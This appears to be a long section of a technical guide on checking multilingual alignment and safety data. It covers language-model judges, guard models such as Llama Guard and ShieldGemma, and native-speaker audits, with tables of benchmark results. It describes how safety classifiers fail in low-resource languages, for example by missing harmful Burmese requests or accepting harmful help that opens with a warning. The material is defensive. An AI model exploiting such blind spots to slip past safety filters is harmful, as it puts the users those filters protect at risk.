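Zubiaga and colleagues also tested how much a judge improves with training. They machine-translated 100,000 scored English answers into Spanish and Basque and trained three models with 8 billion parameters on them. The table gives the average correlation between the judges' scores and the reference scores on RECON, a test set of 500 examples.

| Languages of the training data | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
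|---|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English only | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish only | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque only | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

Training the judge helped in every language, even when it used only English examples. Training on all three languages together was best for Spanish and Basque, though it made the judge somewhat less accurate in English. But Doddapaneni and colleagues found that separate judges did better than a joint one in their six languages, so developers should test both arrangements.

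Adapting a model to the language mattered as much as training it to judge. Latxa, a version of Llama adapted to Basque, scored 0.745 in Basque but only 0.266 in Spanish before it was trained as a judge. After training, it scored 0.805 in Basque and 0.816 in Spanish. Developers should probably start with a model adapted to the target language if they can find one.

These results provide little evidence about whether the judges can recognise bad Basque. GPT-4o wrote each answer in RECON to deserve a particular score from 1 to 5, and that target serves as the reference score. Professional translators then corrected the Basque versions so that they read naturally. Even the bad answers the judges saw were therefore in sound Basque, whereas answers from a weak generator may contain invented words and wrong endings.

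The benefit also shrank on unfamiliar material. Zubiaga and colleagues tested their judges on FLASK, a set of 2,000 examples scored by people under a different scheme. Training made the larger models worse on this set. The smaller models improved, but still did less well than large models without this training. Mendonça and colleagues' coherence judge showed the same weakness. It ranked first on data like its training set but near the bottom on a separate set of human ratings, behind GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. A trained judge is therefore a good choice when native speakers have scored a few thousand examples of the kind it will filter. Otherwise, a large general model is safer, subject to the same tests.

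### Checking preference pairs

Preference pairs need their own tests because a judge can be biased in ways that scoring doesn't reveal. The best-known example is position bias, where the order of the answers affects the choice. The remedy is to run the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and keep only the pairs where it picks the same answer both times.

Suppose a judge recognises the better answer in 40% of pairs, always chooses the longer answer in 20%, and picks whichever comes first in the other 40%. The longer answer is the better one half the time. If the judge sees 10,000 pairs once each, in random order, 70% of its labels will be right. Judging each pair again with the answers swapped reveals the 4,000 pairs decided by position, which can then be discarded. Of the remaining 6,000, 4,000 are right because the judge recognised the better answer, 1,000 are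 right by luck, and 1,000 are wrong. This reduces the share of wrong labels from 30% to 17%. Swapping can't remove the remaining errors, because the judge's preference for length doesn't depend on order.

Language-model judges can be very unstable. Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages five times, in random order. According to the survey, only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers and 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones kept their rank in all five attempts. Ranking seven answers is harder than choosing between two, and some answers may have been nearly equal in quality. Still, a developer who built preference pairs from a single ranking would have trained on many preferences that were due to chance.

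Judges can also be biased toward English, which matters especially for low-resource languages. While developing an evaluation with GPT-4o and Llama judges, Raju and colleagues (2024) noticed that the judges tended to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language. A preference dataset built from such judgments would teach a model to answer Thai or Slovenian speakers in English. Running language identification on both answers before judging removes the most obvious cases.

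Pairwise comparisons and scores can also conflict. In the Bashkir study, Mistral-7B won 53% of its pairwise comparisons with other models' texts and YandexGPT won 44%, but the native speakers scored YandexGPT clearly higher on every criterion. Neither model lost a comparison, so the judges never directly preferred one to the other. Arabov and Khaybullina suspect that a preference for longer texts helped Mistral, but they didn't control for length. Depending on the model, 32% to 62% of the comparisons ended in a tie, which leaves fewer pairs to train on.

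A developer can test a judge on preference pairs by asking native speakers to choose between the answers in about 200 of the pairs, with ties allowed, and counting how often the judge's label is the reverse of theirs. The developer can also add pairs with a known winner, such as a sound answer against the same answer with a wrong dose, a short correct answer against a long faulty one, and an answer in the requested language against an equally good one in English. Safety pairs need separate tests, because a judge may prefer the more helpful answer to a dangerous request.

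Some developers replace the prompted judge with a reward model, which learns from preference pairs to score answers. Benchmarks for reward models contain pairs with a known better answer and measure how often the model scores that answer higher. MM-Eval (Son and colleagues, 2024) tests judges across many languages. Such benchmarks can help developers draw up a shortlist, but a good result can't replace a test on their own pairs. A benchmark translated from English has the same limitation as RECON if translators have cleaned up the language, because both answers in every pair will be well written and a reward model could do well without being able to tell natural Basque from broken Basque.

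### Whether newer judges have closed the gap

Most of the evidence comes from models at least one generation old. Even the October 2026 study by Mehrabi and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The newest judges in these studies are GPT-5.1, which Chung and Freienthal included in a side test, and GPT-5.2, which Zubiaga and colleagues used as a baseline. None of the studies compares a frontier model from the second half of 2026 with native speakers of a low-resource language.

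There is some reason to expect judges to improve. In Fu and Liu's results, average consistency across languages rose from a kappa of 0.13 with GPT-3.5 to 0.29 with GPT-4o, over both kinds of verdict. Models that write a language better will probably also judge it better, though the two abilities may not improve at the same rate.

Agreement between new judge models could easily be mistaken for progress. In a side test, Chung and Freienthal had six judges score the same Finnish dialogues: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 in two settings, Qwen3-32B, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B. The results differed by less than 0.02. Even the cheapest model may judge Finnish as well as the best, or all six judges may miss the same things. The test can't show which is true because no Finnish speaker rated the dialogues.

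## Checking harmful requests, refusals and safety labels

A safety example usually consists of a request, an answer and a label that marks one of them as safe or unsafe. A translator or a weak generator can change the meaning of one part so that the three no longer fit together, even though each looks fine in the target language. A valid example has to meet four conditions, and the table gives an invented failure of each.

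| Condition | Intended English | What goes wrong | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request still carries the harm in its label | "How do I pick my neighbour's lock?" (harmful) | The translation means "How do I choose a lock for my neighbour?" | To refuse shopping advice |
| The refusal reads as a refusal | "I won't tell you how to open it." | The translation means "I won't tell anyone that you opened it." | To promise secrecy |
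| The safe answer contains no dangerous error | "Never pour water on burning oil." | The translation loses "never" | To give dangerous advice |
| A harmless request has a harmless label | "How do I kill the lice in my daughter's hair?" | The judge knows the word for "kill" but not the word for "lice", and labels the request harmful | To refuse a worried parent |

In real cases, the change in meaning is often less obvious. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government AI safety institutes in which an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used the more neutral word *menyalin* ("copy"), and this affected the model's answer. A safety label taken from the English prompt would not quite fit the Malay one.

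A label can also be wrong even when the translation is accurate. One Cantonese prompt used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether models respect copyright. The annotator applied Canadian law, under which Eliot's copyright expired at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless in Canada. A developer has to decide which country's laws the labels follow before anyone can check them.

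Refusals take different forms in different languages. In Farsi, the models often explained the problem first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without writing "I cannot". The judge recognised Farsi refusals only when they came at the beginning of the answer. It also labelled a Swahili answer that began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal. A developer who kept only the refusals this judge recognised would remove many polite Farsi ones, and the trained model might then refuse in a way Farsi speakers find rude.

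Safe answers can contain dangerous errors, such as the mistranslated medical terms in Tigrinya, but advice can also be bad without any mistranslation. One prompt asked what to do about a neighbour who was making unlicensed firearms. The English answer said to avoid contact and report it to the authorities, while the Farsi answer recommended talking to the neighbour, and the judge accepted it. The judge could also be too strict. It accepted an English ballad about Caleb, who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected a Farsi version about Perto because it "implicitly endorses the use of illegal weapons".

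### Guard models and safety judges as filters

A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Most current ones, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models with extra training on labelled examples. A safety judge is a general language model that receives a written safety rubric. Developers use both in three ways:

- To confirm labels, they run the guard on every request and look for cases where its verdict differs from the intended label.
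- To filter answers, they delete those that the guard calls unsafe.
- To assign labels, they accept the guard's verdict on text that has no label yet.

Assigning labels is the riskiest use, because every harmful request that the guard misses enters the training data with the label "safe". Confirming labels is safer as long as a person reads the mismatches. If the developer deletes the mismatches instead, a guard that misses most harmful Burmese requests will remove most of them from the dataset, including those that use words it doesn't recognize.

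Developers should also count how often a judge returns no verdict. *CultureGuard* (2025), which presents a multilingual guard model, left closed models such as GPT-4o out of its comparison because the providers' safety filters blocked the test prompts. When other models declined to classify an item, it counted the refusal as a verdict of "unsafe". This is reasonable for harmful items, but if a judge declines to classify a harmless question about lice, the refusal is recorded as a false alarm and looks the same as an actual verdict of "unsafe".

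### Answers that neither comply nor refuse

A guard checks for harmful content, and an off-topic or garbled answer usually contains none. If the guard has only two labels, it gives such an answer the same label as a good refusal.

The annotator in the institutes' Telugu test noted that many answers were labeled "harmless" only because they had nothing to do with the prompt. One prompt asked whether a named man in Yokohama was a girl's biological parent. The model wrote barely comprehensible Telugu about a film star, then switched to English and described where Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes added an "N.A." label for such answers during the exercise.

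Suppose a generator answers 100 dangerous requests in a weak language. It refuses 45, complies with 15 and writes irrelevant text for the other 40. A guard that labels answers only as safe or unsafe, and makes no errors, would label 85 of them safe. If the developer trains on those 85, nearly half will teach the model to answer dangerous requests with irrelevant text.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing safety benchmarks for the same confusion between safety and basic language failure. It instead gives a model fixed answers and measures which one the model assigns a higher probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. That works for testing a model, but a developer checking a dataset has to assess the text already in it.

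A separate label for answers that neither comply nor refuse solves most of the problem. Two yes-or-no questions are enough to assign it:

1. Does the answer give any of the help that the harmful request asks for? If so, it complies, even if it opens with a warning.
2. If not, could someone tell from the answer that it declines the request? If so, it refuses. Otherwise it does neither.

The second question separates a polite refusal from a misunderstanding. In the institutes' Farsi test, a model responded to a question about creating malware with general information about software development and never mentioned malware. A guard would label this response safe, and it might be a very indirect refusal, but it belongs under "neither" because nobody could learn from it how to refuse.

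Developers shouldn't train on these answers as refusals. Many such answers are also a sign that the generator doesn't understand the language well enough for the task. In such cases the Telugu annotator would have preferred a plain statement that the model didn't understand, but the models rarely gave one.

### Guard models outside their strong languages

*SEA-Guard* (2026) compares guard models in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Results were worst in Burmese. The table includes AUC, which measures how well a guard's scores separate harmful from harmless items across all cutoffs. An AUC of 100 is perfect, and about 50 is no better than guessing.

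| Guard model | F1, English | F1, Burmese | AUC, English | AUC, Burmese | False alarms, English | False alarms, Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.5 | 56.6 | 92.1 | 77.2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 73.9 | 23.8 | 82.8 | 45.1 | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 64.6 | 41.5 | 78.2 | 70.3 | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 42.2 | 3.1 | 79.1 | 57.2 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

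ShieldGemma 2B raised no false alarms in Burmese because it flagged almost nothing. Its F1 of 3.1 without false alarms implies that it caught less than 2% of the harmful items. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard for requests and reports over-refusal and missed harm separately for each language, which would expose such a failure.

AUC helps a developer decide what to do about a weak guard. ShieldGemma 9B lost over a third of its F1 in Burmese but much less of its AUC. A lower cutoff, set with examples labelled by native speakers, might therefore recover some of the missed harm. Changing the cutoff would not help Llama Guard 3 1B, whose Burmese scores were no better than guesses. A guard's results in neighbouring languages don't reliably predict its results in Burmese. Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 between 72 and 77 in the other six languages.

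In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested eight guard models and seven general models on ten African languages. They started from questions that 155 African professionals, such as health workers and lawyers, had written for an earlier project. GPT-5 turned each question into a short safety policy, and two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke it. Google Translate then translated everything. The tested models had to decide whether the assistant in each conversation had broken the policy. The table gives F1 scores for some of the tested models.

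| Model | All in English | African conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

English scores predicted scores in African languages poorly. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard scored almost the same in English, but the larger one did far worse when everything was in an African language. PolyGuard did no worse outside English, though its English score was already low. Eleven of the 15 models did better with the policy in English, which is another reason to keep the rubric in English.

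The drop may partly reflect bad translations. If a translation loses the sentence that broke the policy, a guard correctly approves the conversation, but the benchmark counts this as an error. Abdullahi and colleagues filtered the translations with a score from a GPT-based metric and set the cutoff with native speakers of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, who checked 20 items each. They had no native-speaker validator for the other six languages, which include Nyanja and Luganda, the two with the highest error rates. The metric gave the Ewe policies an average of 95 and the Igbo ones 43, although Igbo has many more speakers. Google Translate may be better at Ewe, or the metric may be unreliable for Ewe.

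Training a guard on more languages helps. On CultureGuard's multilingual test, a guard trained only in English averaged 64.2, while one with the same base model and multilingual training data averaged 81.7. But a guard that supports many languages may not have had safety training in all of them. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard for 100 languages whose safety training used 13, all high-resource. The developers chose one or two from each group of similar languages and relied on the base model to carry the training over to the rest. Buyers should ask which languages the training data contained.

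### Safety judges on advice and on explicit harm

General language models often disagree about what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 356 requests with answers by GPT-4o-mini. Of the requests, 300 were for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people, and 56 concerned explicit harm such as violence, self-harm and crime. They used Google Translate to produce versions in French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

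The table shows how much the six judges agreed on whether an answer was safe, for four of the languages. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two raters.

| Language | Regulated advice and decisions | Explicit harm |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Arabic | −0.01 | 0.60 |
| Hindi | −0.03 | 0.48 |
| Telugu | −0.04 | 0.42 |

The judges' labels for answers that gave advice agreed no more than chance would predict, even in English. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges accepted most of them. A developer could reduce this kind of disagreement by stating in the rubric what advice a model may give and which warnings it must include.

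Individual judges were also inconsistent in judging the same answer in different languages. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled an English answer safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English answer had none either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed that this judge was better at assessing what an answer contained than at detecting what it left out. GPT-4o-mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in all six languages, but it had also written the answers, so its consistency provides little reassurance.

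Agreement may have been better on explicit harm because GPT-4o-mini mostly answered those requests with refusals or standard disclaimers, which are easy to recognise. The result doesn't show that the judges would notice a harmful answer in Telugu. The study also had no human labels, so it could measure the judges' consistency but not their accuracy.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's safety verdicts with the majority verdict of native speakers in six African languages. The two agreed in 65.1% of cases on average, with 79.8% agreement in Swahili but only 57.0% in Amharic. The newer judges Gemini 3.5 and Opus 5 averaged only 68–70%.

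### The safety institutes' joint exercise

The Malay, Farsi and Telugu cases come from an exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The institutes gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. A third model judged the answers, and people at the institutes then labelled them.

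| Language of the prompts | Judge and human disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

The table is not good evidence that the judge reads Swahili better than Japanese. It lists the language of the prompts, and the models often answered in another one. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and another 42% in Mandarin, and over 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English. The institutes also tested different material. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out attempts to get around safeguards, which caused the most disagreement in every other non-English language where the institutes tested them. The figures may also mix two kinds of disagreement. The French team reports that the judge and the annotators disagreed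 in only 3% of cases about whether an answer was acceptable, but in 8% about whether it was a refusal.

In the Japanese study, annotators found 111 of 800 answers unacceptable. The judge rejected 52 of those 111 (47%) and none of the answers the annotators accepted. Deleting the answers it rejected would have lowered the share of unacceptable ones from 13.9% to 7.9%. The true catch rate may be lower, because the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked and may have been influenced by them.

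The judge also recognised only 217 of the 376 refusals that the annotators found, but the annotators agreed every time it labelled an answer a refusal. All 59 unacceptable answers that it missed were among the 531 it labelled acceptable but not refusals. If the same pattern holds in another language, reviewers can spend most of their time on that group and only sample the answers that the judge labels as refusals.

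Disagreements arose most often when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. In Telugu, it approved step-by-step instructions for an advertising campaign that used a deepfake of a brand's spokesperson, citing the short ethics section at the end of the answer.

### Which items a person should always read

A native speaker should read all of the following before they enter the training data:

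- requests where the guard's verdict differs from the intended label
- answers to harmful requests that the judge calls safe but not refusals
- answers that begin or end with a warning but also contain details or instructions
- advice on health, law, money and other regulated subjects
- requests whose harm depends on slang, a word with two meanings, local law, religion or politics
- items on which two judges disagree, or on which one judge changes its verdict between translations
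- items that a judge declined to assess or a provider blocked

The reviewers also need a random sample of everything else, because errors that all the automatic checks share will not appear on this list. Sometimes a developer can't find a qualified reviewer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found nobody who met its requirements for Brunei, Laos, Cambodia or East Timor. In that case, the safest choice is to leave out generated safety data in that language.

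### Briefing reviewers

Reviewers need written rules on which country's laws apply, how much detail counts as help, and whether a warning can ever make harmful help acceptable. The institutes' Cantonese annotator had to accept an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because the guidelines allowed it if the answer included a warning. The annotator thought this rule was questionable. It is better to find such rules in a practice round, where all reviewers label the same 20 or 30 items and then discuss them.

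For each item, the review can follow the same order:

1. Show the request alone, without the English original or the intended label. The reviewer writes one sentence saying what it asks for and whether it is harmful.
2. Show the answer. The reviewer decides whether it complies, refuses or does neither.
3. Ask whether the answer contains a dangerous error or lacks a necessary warning.
4. Reveal the original and the intended label, and ask whether anything has changed in translation.

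The first step matters because a reviewer who has just read "forge" in English may read *menyalin* as "forge" too. The developer should hide the judge's verdict and the generator's name until the reviewer has finished.

### Protecting reviewers

Reading threats, abuse and descriptions of violence for hours can be distressing. Before reviewers accept the work, the developer should tell them what kinds of text they will see and show them a mild sample. Reviewers should be able to exclude whole subjects, skip any item without giving a reason, and stop without losing pay for the time they have worked. The review tool can show each item's subject and hide the text until the reviewer opens it. Short sessions, paid breaks, a mix of harmless items, and access to a counsellor who speaks the reviewer's language also help.

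The developer can remove technical details from an answer and ask reviewers only whether it gives dangerous instructions, since they don't need to know whether the instructions would work. Nobody should test such instructions or search for them online. Sexual material involving children should never enter the dataset or the review queue.

Reviewers from small language communities face further risks. The abusive text may target their own ethnic group, and they may be easy to identify if they are the only reviewers available in their country. In some countries, possessing extremist or blasphemous text can be dangerous, even for research. The developer should check the local law, keep reviewers' names out of the released data, and let reviewers work on a secure system that saves nothing on their own computers.

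### Recording disagreement

Native speakers often disagree about safety. In the Korean part of the institutes' exercise, four reviewers differed considerably in several cases, and some changed their own verdicts when they saw an item again. At least two people should therefore label each safety item independently. The developer should keep both original labels, even after a third reviewer has settled the case, along with the reason for the disagreement. A record could look like this:

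| Field | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Request, in the reviewers' words | A: how to open a neighbour's lock. B: which lock to buy for a neighbour |
| Intended label | Harmful |
| Reviewer labels | A: harmful. B: harmless |
| Judge's label | Harmful |
| Reason for disagreement | The verb has both meanings |
| Decision | Rewrite with an unambiguous verb |

Records of disputes are easy to count if they use a short list of standard reasons: unclear text, changed meaning, unclear rule, different views of local law or custom, and reviewer's mistake. If most disputes come from an unclear rule, the developer should rewrite the rule and have the affected items labelled again. If most come from a word that the generator keeps misusing, the developer can search the whole dataset for that word.

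Some disputes will remain because reasonable speakers have different thresholds for harm. Those items shouldn't carry a firm label in the training data. The developer should keep them in a separate file, because deleting them would hide how many borderline requests the dataset contained.

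## Running a native-speaker audit

In a native-speaker audit, people who grew up speaking the language review a sample of the data. This is the only check described so far that estimates the defect rate directly. It also provides the labels a developer needs to test the automatic screens and the judge. But reviewers make mistakes, so the audit has to measure their errors too.

### The audit of 205 web-crawled corpora

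*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the best-known audit in this field, checked five public datasets of web text used to train translation and language models. One of them, CCAligned, pairs web pages with their translations. Its creators had earlier asked people to check pairs in six languages and reported that over 90% were correct.

Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers who between them knew about 70 languages well. They emphasized the smallest languages and drew 100 random lines for each language they audited in each dataset. One person labelled each line as correct, a wrong translation, the wrong language, or not language at all.

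| Dataset | Languages audited | Correct, all languages counted equally | Correct, weighted by size | Languages with under half correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 |

Of the 205 samples, 87 had fewer than half their lines correct, and 15 had no correct lines. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi. In WikiMatrix, many sentence pairs had the same structure but different facts. One matched an English sentence about Boris Johnson and the UK with a Dutch sentence about Mark Rutte and the Netherlands.

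The gap between the two percentage columns helps explain why these problems went unnoticed. A random line from mC4 has more than a 63% chance of being in one of eight large languages, whose text is nearly all good. A developer who draws one random sample from a multilingual dataset will have the same trouble spotting bad text in smaller languages, so each language needs its own sample.

Some of the volunteers didn't know the language they were labelling and relied on dictionaries and web searches. In OSCAR, where they mainly had to recognise the language, their labels matched a proficient speaker's 98% of the time. In CCAligned, their labels matched 79% of the time when they chose only between correct and incorrect, and 64% for Turkish. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that people who don't know a language can still produce good labels.

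That is reasonable for web text, where the faults are often obvious. Generated text is usually fluent and in the right language, so raters can't find its faults with a dictionary. The 2021 labels also had no category for text that is correct but unnatural, and raters were unsure how to label text in the wrong dialect. They were asked to overlook translation mistakes that preserved the overall meaning, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit on quality.

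### Recruiting and testing speakers

Before recruiting anyone, the developer has to specify the dialect, script and spelling standard, because a language's name is often too broad. *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages* (Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues, 2024) recounts complaints about FLORES, the earlier version of the FLORES+ test set, including that the files for four Arabic dialects were too similar to Standard Arabic and that a Cantonese file contained Mandarin in traditional characters. A reviewer hired to check Arabic, with no dialect specified, might have approved all four dialect files.

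The specification should also cover language mixing. *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) reports difficulties with human evaluators in languages where people often mix in words from another language and spelling isn't standardised. Without a rule, one reviewer may accept an English word in a Hausa answer while another rejects it, even though both are following normal usage.

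If no agency has reviewers for a language, a language coordinator who speaks it and has contacts in the community can recruit them. In *IrokoBench* (2024), a benchmark for African languages, coordinators for 16 of the languages looked for professional translators. For three languages, the translators worked from French because many of them knew it better than English. Reviewers should likewise receive the original in the language they read best.

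In a small community, one person may have to do several jobs. For Giriama, spoken on the Kenyan coast, the coordinator for *LAG-MMLU* (2025) was also a translator. If an audit's coordinator also translates, someone else should review those translations.

A short paid test is better evidence of a reviewer's ability than a degree. It could contain ten correct texts and ten with one known fault each, such as a wrong verb ending, a dropped "not" or a sentence in a neighbouring dialect. The developer should count false alarms as well as faults found, because a candidate who rejects every text will catch all ten faulty ones. A short conversation or voice message in the language can confirm that the candidate speaks the right dialect.

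Reviewers also need subject knowledge for some items. A reviewer who notices every grammatical error may not know the safe dose of a medicine, so a nurse or pharmacist should check the facts in medical answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* advises researchers to document their evaluators' language competence and subject expertise, and the population the evaluators represent.

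### A sample rubric

A single quality score can't show what went wrong, so the rubric should have separate scores for fluency, meaning, factual accuracy, instruction-following and safety. In an invented example, a user asks for a one-sentence answer about how much paracetamol her grandmother can take for a fever. The English answer is "She can take up to two 500 mg tablets every six hours." The translation changes this to "every two hours" and uses the pronoun for small children.

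| Aspect | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points | This item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | A speaker would write it this way | Clear but odd | Broken, or in the wrong language or dialect | 1: wrong pronoun for an elder |
| Meaning | Same as the original | Minor loss | Misleading change | 0: "six" became "two" |
| Factual accuracy | True | Imprecise | False | 0: three times the intended dose |
| Instruction-following | Does everything requested | Misses a detail | Does something else | 2: one sentence, on the question |
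| Safety | Rightly helps or refuses, with no dangerous error | Lacks a useful warning | Dangerous help or error, or a needless refusal | 0: risk of an overdose |

An item with any zero is defective, and the developer counts defective items instead of averaging the scores. Here one changed number caused all three zeros, so the reviewer should record a single fault. Otherwise the audit will seem to have found three separate problems.

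Auditors score meaning by comparing the answer with the English original, or with the brief or source document if the model wrote directly in the target language. They score factual accuracy by checking the answer against the facts, because the original may be wrong too.

The reviewer should mark the exact words at fault. Under the guidelines in *SSA-COMET*, reviewers highlight every stretch of text whose meaning differs and label it as an omission, an addition, a mistranslation or untranslated text. The guidelines also define points on the scale. A score of 34, for example, means the translation keeps some of the meaning but misses significant parts.

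When a question has a marked answer, the reviewer also needs to answer the translated question before seeing the key. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists ways a fluent translation can change which answer is right. If the translation drops "except", the correct option becomes a wrong one. "Increase" and "decrease" may be translated almost identically, and the genetic symbols RR, Rr and rr can become identical in a script without capital letters. A reviewer who only compares the translation with the original could easily miss these errors.

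### From the pilot to the filters

As in the safety review, the developer should hide the generator's name and the judge's verdicts from the reviewers, convert everything to plain formatting, and shuffle the items together. Some items should be good texts written by people, to show how often the reviewers reject good writing.

The pilot works like the practice round for safety reviewers. The raters in Kreutzer and colleagues' audit disagreed about what counted as website boilerplate or as a short phrase. The label for short phrases also suited Turkish badly, because one Turkish word can express what takes several in English. A pilot could have exposed both problems. If a pilot leads to new rules, the developer should exclude its scores from the final results.

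Two people should then score each item independently. If there isn't enough time for that, they can both score just part of the sample and split the rest. In *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), which tested translations of whole documents, three native speakers of each language reviewed 80 documents each, 30 of which all three reviewed. These 240 readings covered 180 documents, whereas two readings per document would have covered only 120. The smaller overlap covers more of the data but measures agreement less precisely, and it leaves 150 documents with only one opinion.

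Double rating also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both reviewers missed. Suppose a third reviewer confirms that one person found 40 defects and another found 30, including 20 that both found. If the two work independently, the estimated total is

defects = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The first reviewer found 40 defects and the second found 30, 20 of which the first also found, for a total of 50 different defects. The first reviewer therefore caught about 67% of the second's defects. If that rate holds for all defects, there are about 60, and about ten remain undetected. The true number will be higher if some defects are hard for everyone to see, because the reviewers are then more likely to miss the same ones.

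A third reviewer should settle disagreements without knowing who gave which score. The decision is simple if one reviewer overlooked a changed number. If the reviewers disagree about whether a greeting is too formal, the item may need a note that usage varies.

The confirmed defects can then be used to improve the automatic checks. Correcting only the sampled items does little for a dataset of half a million, where the same fault may occur thousands more times. Abdulmumin and colleagues found Hausa texts that used plain "b" and "d" in place of the special letters ɓ and ɗ. A program could list every text with suspiciously few of those special letters.

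A new filter can also discard correct text. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger language identifier to the noisiest parts of CCAligned. Median precision, the share of the kept text that was right, rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. In Lingala, precision rose from 8% to 80%, but the filter discarded half of the correct sentences. The developer should design a filter with half of the audited items, test it on the other half, and then have reviewers read a fresh sample of what passes.

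People can also work on the data while it is being made. *Pragyaan* (Rachamalla, Konakalla and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that combines translation, generated examples and human work. It produced 22,500 instruction examples and 100,000 preference examples in ten Indian languages. Updesh has 9.5 million examples, so people can check only a small fraction of them.

### What reviewers found in text a judge had accepted

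The translated benchmarks in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* are close to alignment data in form. They contain chat requests, school mathematics, science questions and programming tasks. Frontier language models translated them into Indian languages, and a judge scored every translation, with a pass mark of 98%. In the first round, 89.8% passed. A model repaired the failures, and 48.5% of the repaired translations passed when the judge scored them again.

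Native speakers then reviewed all the remaining failures and a random 20% of the translations that had passed. They found 26.9% of the sampled passes invalid, while 54.8% of the failures needed changes and the rest were acceptable. The most common faults were technical terms left in English or spelled out in the local script, mistranslations, and missing or repeated content.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many faulty translations the judge caught in the final round. Out of 10,000 translations, about 9,475 would pass and 525 would fail. About 2,549 of the passes would be invalid, and about 288 of the failures would need changes. The judge would therefore have stopped only 288 of 2,837 faulty translations, or about 10%. It would also have rejected about 3% of the sound ones.

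The estimate treats "needed changes" and "invalid" as the same thing, which they may not be. It also depends on which translations the reviewers saw. The paper's text describes the 20% as a sample of all translations that passed, but its diagram shows a sample of only the repaired translations that passed. If the diagram is right, the 26.9% applies only to a small and difficult group, and the rate among translations that passed in the first round is unknown.

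Results also varied widely between languages. Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali translations valid but only 49.2% of the Urdu and 46.6% of the Tamil ones. These rates may include failures as well as passes. Because each language had its own reviewers, the low Tamil figure could reflect bad translations or strict reviewers. Giving reviewers in every language some items with the same planted faults would help show whether differences in strictness explain the gap.

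In Nepali, reviewers edited 60.3% of the translations, even though they considered nearly all of them valid. A developer who took the edit rate as the defect rate would have thrown away a lot of good data. The review form should therefore have separate questions for whether an item is unfit for training and whether the reviewer would still edit it.

Other recent audits found lower rates, from 0.27% zero ratings in Updesh to 5–12.7% wrong translations in IndicDBBench. The audits used different tasks and standards, so these figures can't show which generator is best.

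### Faults in professional translations

Professional translations are often used as the standard for the other checks, and FLORES and FLORES+ are among the most common choices. For an early version, evaluators scored a 20% sample in each language and required at least 90 out of 100, but native speakers have since found many errors.

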